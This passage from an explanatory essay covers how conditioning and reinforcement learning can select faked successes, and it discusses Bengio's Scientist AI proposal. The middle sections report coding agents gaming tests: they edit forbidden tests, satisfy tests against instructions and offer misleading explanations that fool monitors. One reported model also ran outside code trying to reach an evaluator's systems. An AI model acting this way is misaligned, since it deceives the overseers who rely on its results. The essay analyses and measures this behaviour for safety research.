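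Yang and colleagues' method also removes luck in the rewards. It learns a compact description of how an attempt will continue, and requires that this description contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the action already provide. It then samples many descriptions, estimates the average return of each and conditions on the best. In tests with two slot machines, it came close to the best possible result at every setting, while return-conditioned models couldn't choose between the machines. Yang and colleagues also point out that a model conditioned on group averages may mix two quite different strategies if they have the same average.

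Both remedies amount to treating actions as interventions, which change what follows but give no information about hidden causes. To see why, write the probability of a whole attempt as a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

P(attempt | z) = ∏ P(action | history, z) × ∏ P(response | history, action, z).

Conditioning on a return changes both the product of the action probabilities and the product of the environment's response probabilities. The agent can reproduce the first change by choosing different actions, but it cannot reproduce the second, which is luck. If we condition instead on a variable z that carries no information about the responses, the second product keeps the environment's true probabilities, and the result is the distribution we would get by setting the actions and letting the world respond. Paster and colleagues describe their approach as avoiding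 explicit causal inference through a careful choice of goals.

This equivalence requires the environment to respond to the agent as it did in the data. It fails when the people who produced the data knew something that the records leave out, as in the box game of Ortega and colleagues. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a model that copies a trader who can always tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. Removing luck from the target doesn't help, because the trader's records contain no losses. Douglas and colleagues recommend training the model again on the results of its own actions, some of which will be losses.

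### How much imitating success improves a policy

Developers often use a simpler version of this method to train language models. They let the model try each task repeatedly, then train it to copy only the successful attempts. Russo proves that imitating these attempts exactly can't lower the true success rate (*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, ICML 2026).

The proof is short for a single decision. Let Q be the chance that an action succeeds and V the average of Q under the original policy. By Bayes' theorem, imitating the successes multiplies each action's probability by Q/V. The new success rate is then the average of Q² divided by V, which equals

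V + Var(Q)/V,

where Var(Q), the variance, measures how much success rates differ between the actions. Since a variance is never negative, the success rate can't fall. In the slot-machine example it rises from 18% to 50%, which is a large improvement but still far below the 90% available from the good machine.

The method improves the success rate very little when the choice of action has little effect on success. Russo considers two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, an increase of 1% of the possible gain.

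The guarantee applies only if "success" means what the developer wants. Many developers count an attempt as a success when its score exceeds some threshold, and Russo shows how this can select for volatility. In the example, the original policy picks each of 100 options equally often. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually scores close to that. The table uses a volatile option from the middle of Russo's range to represent all 99.

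| Scores selected | Chance for the good option | Chance for a volatile option | Good option's share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3% |
| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.8 triples the good option's share. At 0.99, selection favours options that are sometimes excellent by chance, and the policy becomes worse than before.

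Conditioning on success repeatedly can correct excessive caution. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A model conditioned on their wins therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so. Each time we collect the model's own attempts and condition on winning again, the odds of starting with a diamond double, so the probability rises to 50%, then 67%, then 80%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, on a broad class of problems, repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the original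 policy sometimes took.

Repeatedly selecting for the best recorded score will converge on cheating if cheating is the surest way to pass. Luck is less of a problem for a language model that writes text, because adding a word always produces the same longer text with that word at the end. A fixed test that passes a text once will pass it again, but passing may not mean that the text is any good.

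### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model to raise its average score. When they train language models in this way, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this amounts to updating the original model's probabilities on evidence. The training maximises

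average score − β × KL(new model, original model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model that maximises this gives each text x the probability

original probability of x × exp(score of x / β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the original model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof in a few lines. The quantity being maximised equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and this formula, so it is highest when the two are the same.

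If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the formula gives every pass the same multiplier, whether it is honest or not. Training therefore makes passes more common but leaves the proportion of cheats among them unchanged. Suppose the original model solves a problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats its way to a pass in 1%. About 91% of its passes are cheats, both before and after training. With a small enough β, training raises the pass rate from 1.1% to nearly 100%, so about 91% of all attempts at the problem are then cheats.

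Scores on a scale can raise this proportion. If cheats score 1 and honest solutions score 0.9, a β of 0.02 multiplies the odds of a cheat by e⁵, or about 148. As β shrinks further, training becomes more like the search in the vault example, which takes the highest-scoring plan however rare it was initially. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text or texts.

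Real training only approximates this. It may stop before it reaches the optimum, and it can't reinforce a cheat that never turns up in the model's attempts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how scores rise during training. Hubinger and colleagues say that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. But the link to conditioning doesn't depend entirely on the penalty. Russo shows that, with pass/fail scores, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE repeatedly collects new attempts and takes a small step towards imitating the successful ones.

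### When errors have heavier tails than true value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that an unreliable score may be no evidence of quality, however high it is. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

They write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Their theorem about selecting high scores has four conditions:

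- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Formally, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- Large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

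Under these conditions, the average V among candidates that score at least t approaches the average V among all candidates as t rises. At very high thresholds, selecting by score therefore gives about the same average V as picking at random.

The following example meets all four conditions. V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise includes an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1.

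| Score at least | Average true value | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.2 | almost 100% |

Selection works well up to a score of about 3. Above that, large true values become rare much faster than large errors do, just as real success becomes rarer than fakery in the formula for the faked share. A score of 10 is almost always an ordinary value plus a large error.

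Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite for errors with light tails. Suppose P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, where X is the error, and the true value V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit. Then the average true value of the selected candidates rises without bound as the score threshold rises. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on X. If value and error are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, candidates that score at least 10 have an average true value of about 5, so about half of their score is error, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

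The problem remains even with a penalty for drift. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something with an enormous score. The constant Z in the formula of Korbak and colleagues is then infinite, so the formula no longer defines a best policy. Kwa and colleagues caution that actual training may not produce such a policy.

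Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are models trained to score text as people would, to see whether their scores are light-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one reward model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but its results on random strings of words were ambiguous. A search for unusually high scores found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model had only about an e⁻¹³⁴⁰ chance of writing it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that current reward models are probably light-tailed, though they couldn't search all possible texts.

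Even if errors have light tails, selecting for high scores may not select for high true value when the errors depend on that value. If large errors occur only among candidates of middling value, the highest scores will come from those candidates, even if the errors average out to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that training too hard against a reward model eventually lowers real quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence is the reason.

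Cheating is an extreme case of dependence, since by definition it produces a pass only where there was no real success. A pass/fail test also has no ever-higher scores to select. The theorem therefore has little bearing on such tests, where the share of passes that are faked depends on how often an agent cheats and how often it succeeds honestly. It is more relevant to scores without a ceiling, such as trading profits.

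### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, usually learn whether they have succeeded from tests that run their code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often these agents cheat. It alters the tests for 349 real software repair tasks and 103 harder programming puzzles to contradict the written instructions, which makes honest success impossible. One version changes a single expected answer, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents are told that the instructions take priority, so any agent that passes has violated the instructions.

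On the versions with contradictory tests, the chance of real success, s, is zero in the formula for the faked share, so the pass rate measures fq, the chance that an agent fakes success. The table shows these pass rates for two OpenAI models.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| The same, with an option to stop and alert a person | 9% | 12% |
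| Puzzles, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Puzzles, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the impossible repairs under strict instructions and 55% under looser ones. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with one altered answer. The agents either changed the tests, which the researchers had forbidden, or wrote code to satisfy the tests instead of the instructions.

The strict instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. The loosest ones told them to follow the specification and also pass every test, which was impossible, so some of those passes may reflect a confusing request more than a tendency to cheat. Confusing instructions don't explain the repair results, though. Changing a few sentences of the instructions or giving the agent an honest alternative to cheating can change f several-fold, so f is not a fixed property of a model.

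Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still cheat in other ways.

Zhong and colleagues also had language models check records of the agents' work for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on the puzzles. On the more complicated repairs, the weaker monitor caught 42–50% and the stronger one 57–65%. Some agents said their changes preserved compatibility with older software, and a monitor accepted the explanation. In the earlier case, with ten cheating passes for each honest one, a monitor that caught 60% of the cheats and never rejected honest work would leave four cheats for each honest pass, so 80% of the accepted passes would still be cheats.

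### Newer models and harder tasks

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Besides faked records, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, such as freeing up storage space by deleting a file that another team still needs.

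The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, including failed attempts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read the records to keep cheats out of the published scores. The institute also found that asking the models was no substitute for reading the records, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

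More capable models don't consistently cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear trend and attributes the differences largely to how developers train each model. The leading models' low cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests support this explanation.

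If the argument about faked records is right, cheats should make up a larger share of passes as tasks get harder and honest success becomes rarer, unless cheating becomes rarer at least as fast. None of these studies reports that share at different levels of difficulty. The rates from Gray Swan and AISI can't supply it, because they count cheats among all runs. For example, if an agent cheats successfully in 8% of runs, cheats make up a tenth of its passes when it succeeds honestly in 72% of runs, and half when it succeeds honestly in 8%.

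The most closely related evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who sorted their impossible repairs by the difficulty of the original tasks. Agents cheated more on the easier ones, although the researchers had thought the reverse might happen. They suggest that a difficult repair may require an agent to spend longer understanding the software, even just to pass the tests. Successful cheating can therefore become rarer as tasks get harder, contrary to the simplest version of the argument, which holds fq constant. But this doesn't show how the share of cheats among passes changes as solvable tasks get harder. If a harder task halves the rate of successful cheating but divides the rate of honest success by ten, the ratio of cheats to honest passes still rises fivefold.

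Two other observations suggest that failure encourages cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the repairs with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. When AISI accidentally set an unsolvable hacking task, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. But the first effect is small, and the second is a single case.

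A direct experiment would give agents solvable tasks at several levels of difficulty, with the same access to the visible tests at every level. The researchers would check every pass against hidden tests, have people read a sample of the records, and report the share of passes at each level that were cheats. ImpossibleBench could supply part of the data, since Zhong and colleagues collected 2,300 records of agents passing the original repair tasks. They examined some of the passes their monitors had flagged and found that most were cheats.

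## A predictor trained to separate facts from claims

The predictors described so far accept conditions only on records. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to build a predictor that people can ask about facts instead. He calls the design the Scientist AI and is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal.

The predictor estimates how likely a statement such as "this drug cures the disease" is to be true, given any other statements the user assumes, rather than continuing documents. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a broad prior over causal models of the world on the whole dataset. No network could compute this posterior exactly, so training can only bring the predictor closer to it.

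### Rewriting the training text

A process called *contextualization* takes the same text that developers use for ordinary language models and turns each piece into a statement that should be true. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proved theorems enter the dataset in a special factual form, "X is true". Everything else enters as a communication act, "someone said X", with who said it, where and when. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this includes text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!".

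A record that someone made a claim can be true even if the claim is false. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that the Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about those people without necessarily becoming more confident that the Earth is flat.

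In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers would choose the form for a whole source at a time, such as a database of proofs. They wouldn't have to check every statement.

During training, whenever the dataset records that someone claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation for the claim and assign it a probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain the claim. An ordinary language model given source labels, which identify where a text came from, still predicts only text. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished procedure for it.

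### A press release announcing a cure

Suppose a company announces that its new drug cures a disease. Training an ordinary language model on the press release adjusts the model to make each successive word more probable. After training on many press releases, the model can continue a similar headline with plausible trial figures and a quotation from the chief executive. It may also have learned something about which drugs work, but a user who types in the headline gets only the rest of a press release.

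For the Scientist AI, the same text becomes "the company said in a press release on 3 March that its drug cures the disease". The Explainer might generate the explanation that the drug works, that the company misread its data, or that it needed to attract investors. Training rewards explanations that fit both the release and the rest of the dataset. If the drug works, that also explains later reports from doctors and a fall in deaths. If it doesn't, the company's misreading of its data might explain both the release and a regulator's later refusal to approve the drug.

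The user can then ask separately whether the company announced a cure and whether the drug works. The probability that the company announced a cure is close to 1. For the probability that the drug works, the correct answer is about 9%, using the bottom row of the table in the first section, where real success has a prior chance of 0.1% and a fake has a prior chance of 1%. Fakery is just as likely as with an ordinary predictor, but the user would see a low number instead of a convincing document.

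### From proofs to medicine

Few of the questions people want to ask have verified answers in the dataset. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method needs some verified facts, mainly to teach the predictor what the factual form means. Training on theorems doesn't teach the predictor about psychology, but it does teach it how to express a property of the world as opposed to something a person said. The predictor then has to apply the same distinction to medicine or politics, where almost everything it has seen is a claim.

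Bengio and colleagues expect this to work, based on two assumptions. The first is that the causal models that best explain the data will contain facts about the world, because one fact can explain many claims from different people that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. The second is that the predictor will interpret factual statements as people intend them, given enough data and computing power. They support both assumptions with informal arguments and propose tests, such as asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

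The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine the predictor generalising well from the hard sciences to psychology, but could also imagine it failing to. Bengio replied that any failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. This is reasonable to expect if the predictor interprets the question correctly but has too little evidence, though it could be confidently wrong if it misinterprets the question.

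### Withholding without lying

Bengio's claim about safety in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) depends on this difference. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". It trains on statements that are certainly true or false, and with enough data and computing power it should learn which other statements follow from them. He argues that people can trust the predictor when it is confident, and that at worst it will answer "unknown" to some questions it could have settled.

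Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio would ask the predictor whether, for example, the posterior probability of harm lies between 90% and 95%. That question has a definite answer even though the harm is uncertain. If the predictor withheld information, a system that acts only when the predictor is confident that the risk is low would miss some useful actions but stay safe. Bengio therefore thinks the design is enough for safety, though he accepts that it doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

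The argument fails if the predictor learns a slightly different meaning for the factual form. Suppose it takes "X is true" to mean "a careful person would certify X". This reading fits every correctly verified fact in the training data. But if a thief in the SmartVault fooled the camera perfectly, the predictor would behave like the human simulator and confidently give a false answer instead of withholding a true one.

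Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement has to fit a network of evidence, including measurements, contradictions and claims from many sources. They add that a hidden second meaning would make the explanation longer. This helps if the theft leaves traces. For example, the diamond might later appear at an auction, which "the diamond was stolen" would explain much better than "a careful person would say it was safe". But if no trace reaches the dataset, the evidence gives the predictor little reason to prefer one meaning to the other.

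In his 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning, and suggested testing whether the statements' meanings still match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This test could catch a statement that had come to mean something unrelated, but it would be much worse at catching a drift towards what people would say, because ordinary language models are trained on what people say.

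### What the 2026 paper proves

Bengio and colleagues' formal results mostly concern whether the predictor could develop its own goals. They prove that the posterior treats futures symmetrically if they share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, so swapping the labels of two such futures swaps its answers in the same way. They require training to have this property too, which rules out rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers.

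In a second result, Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. Let Q be the predictor's probability for some statement and P the posterior probability. For any small number ρ, the predictor is overconfident if Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or if Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ. With ρ at 10%, this includes a predictor that assigns a statement more than 95% probability when its posterior probability is less than 90%.

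The proof takes only two sentences because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will receive. Every overconfident answer differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2, and under this assumption differences that large become vanishingly rare. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training would converge this way.

The main safety theorem covers a predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers together still raise the odds of harm above a chosen limit. The theorem states that

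P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks with similar training losses, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. Training makes many rare abilities common, so comparing networks with similar losses tests whether it makes dangerous predictors more common than a lower loss requires. The theorem requires C to be finite, but the bound is useful only if C is much smaller than 1/R.

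Bengio and colleagues show how small R might be by imagining a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but independence matters as much here as it does for witnesses. A single mistaken belief, such as thinking a certain kind of advice is harmless, could cause thousands of these errors at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that such harmful patterns would still be rare among networks with similar losses, and that training would not particularly favour them.

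The theorem offers little protection against faked records, because it measures harm using the posterior. If a forged study results in a high posterior probability that a poison is safe, a predictor that recommends the poison doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior will reflect the relevant hazards.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports no experiments and describes its argument as a formal case resting on assumptions. Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two planned comparisons. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing model and measure whether deception falls as training goes on. The second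 is cheaper, but the paper's theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem assumes that training starts from a random network.

In early work, most of the open-weight models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces capability. Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

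### Assuming the cure instead of the record

If the factual form means what it should, conditioning on "the drug works" rules out faked records as an explanation, because by definition a fake can't occur in a world where the drug works. The user could assume that some drug cures the disease and then ask which protein it acts on, without supplying a press release or a paper.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only questions in this factual form, not questions about what an agent would do. Users then couldn't ask what a brilliant researcher would write, which is close to what people do when they prompt a text predictor with an impressive title. They would have to build a solution from the probabilities of separate statements, perhaps with the Explainer proposing which statements to consider.

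The protection depends on how accurately the predictor represents the condition. If it has learned to treat "the drug works" as "experts would certify that the drug works", the user is conditioning on a record again. That would exclude fakes that experts can detect, but fakes that fool them would be as likely as before.

### A fabricated trial in a trusted database

A direct measurement can be false too. Suppose a database of clinical trials lists 95 of 100 patients as cured, but someone invented the result. The prior chances are the same as for the press release, and if the drug were useless, this many patients would recover by luck only one time in a million. The probability that the drug works depends on how the result is worded during contextualization.

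| Statement in the dataset | Explanations that remain possible | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| "The database lists 95 of 100 patients as cured" | Real cure, luck or fabrication | about 9% |
| "95 of 100 patients were cured" | Real cure or luck | about 99.9% |

The second wording treats the cures as certain, which rules out fabrication before the predictor processes any evidence. If the trial's director later confesses, the first probability falls towards zero. With the second wording, the predictor can assign probability only to other explanations for the confession.

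In their formal model, Bengio and colleagues assume that only true things are observed. They acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and recommend checking data quality and withholding more answers where safety is at stake. Bengio came closer to the first wording in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described scientific data as hard facts about observations that might need their own form, and said that noise or even a cheating experimenter would be fine. But LawZero's example of a factual statement is "the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F", which describes the weather, not the thermometer readings.

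Bengio also expects a small percentage of false "facts" to make little difference. This is plausible when the predictor is learning what the factual form means, since a few errors among millions of proofs and program outputs wouldn't obscure the pattern. It is much less plausible when the predictor has to answer a question that depends on one of those errors. Labelling whole sources at once increases the risk, because a fabricated trial gets the same label as every genuine trial in the database.

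The first wording is safer, but it turns the measurement back into a record whose reliability the predictor has to work out. Even "the company said X" can be false if somebody forged the press release. When an audience member asked about data poisoning, Bengio replied that engineers would have to secure the collection process and make sure that text attributed to a web page came from that page. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to rule out attacks on the contextualization process.

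### Strange causes of a real success

Conditioning on a fact still changes the probabilities of its causes. Suppose ordinary medicine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of curing a disease within the next month. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone secretly has an AI system far more capable than any known one, which would have a 10% chance of finding the cure in that time. Given that a real cure appears within the month, there is about a 91% chance that the secret AI found it. The cure is real, but a plan based on this world might involve building the AI.

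*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the proposal, similarly objects that if somebody asked how to cure cancer, the answer could include making an AI agent to do it. A loosely worded description of success can also come true in worse ways, as when "Nobody has the disease in 2030" is true because everyone who had it has died.

The 2026 paper considers the possibility that a hidden malicious agent becomes the leading explanation for the data, though it doesn't analyse improbable conditions of this kind. Bengio and colleagues answer that people could discover this by asking the predictor, and that its estimates of harm would rise, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. The same reply works fairly well here. A manipulator's forged paper hides where it came from, but a user of the Scientist AI could ask how likely a secret AI is, given the cure,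 and should get about 91%.

The user could then add "and no such AI exists" to the condition. With a text predictor, this would be one more record that a manipulator could fake, but here it rules out the secret AI. The user still has to think of each unwanted cause and describe it correctly. Each addition also makes the condition less probable, and the predictor may have little evidence about such unusual worlds.

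The user can avoid the problem by asking about an intervention, such as whether patients would recover if doctors gave them a particular drug, instead of assuming a cure and inferring where it came from. Giving the drug is not evidence about secret AI systems. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to handle interventions on its own published answers, and suggest training it on statements about interventions drawn from causal models.

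*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that a predictor could learn causes without acting in the world, because correlations alone can't determine them. A commenter replied that causes generally come before effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. These include the results of randomised trials, so the predictor wouldn't have to rely on correlations alone. It would have less evidence about treatments unlike any that people have tried.

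A user who asks about many drugs and picks the most promising is also running a search. Suppose that ten of a million compounds work, and the predictor assigns a high probability of working to all ten, but also to one in 10,000 of the others. It is overconfident on only 0.01% of the questions, yet about 100 of the 110 compounds it rates highly don't work. The exact posterior would avoid this problem if its prior were sound, because about 95 of every 100 statements it rated at 95% would be true, no matter how the user found them.

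Bengio discussed a similar danger with 80,000 Hours, that a separately trained agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He would have the predictor estimate the uncertainty of each of its answers, and train the agent and the guardrail as one network so that the agent avoids questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. In a drug search, this would remove the useless compounds whose ratings had a high estimated uncertainty, but not those that the predictor rated highly with a narrow margin of error.
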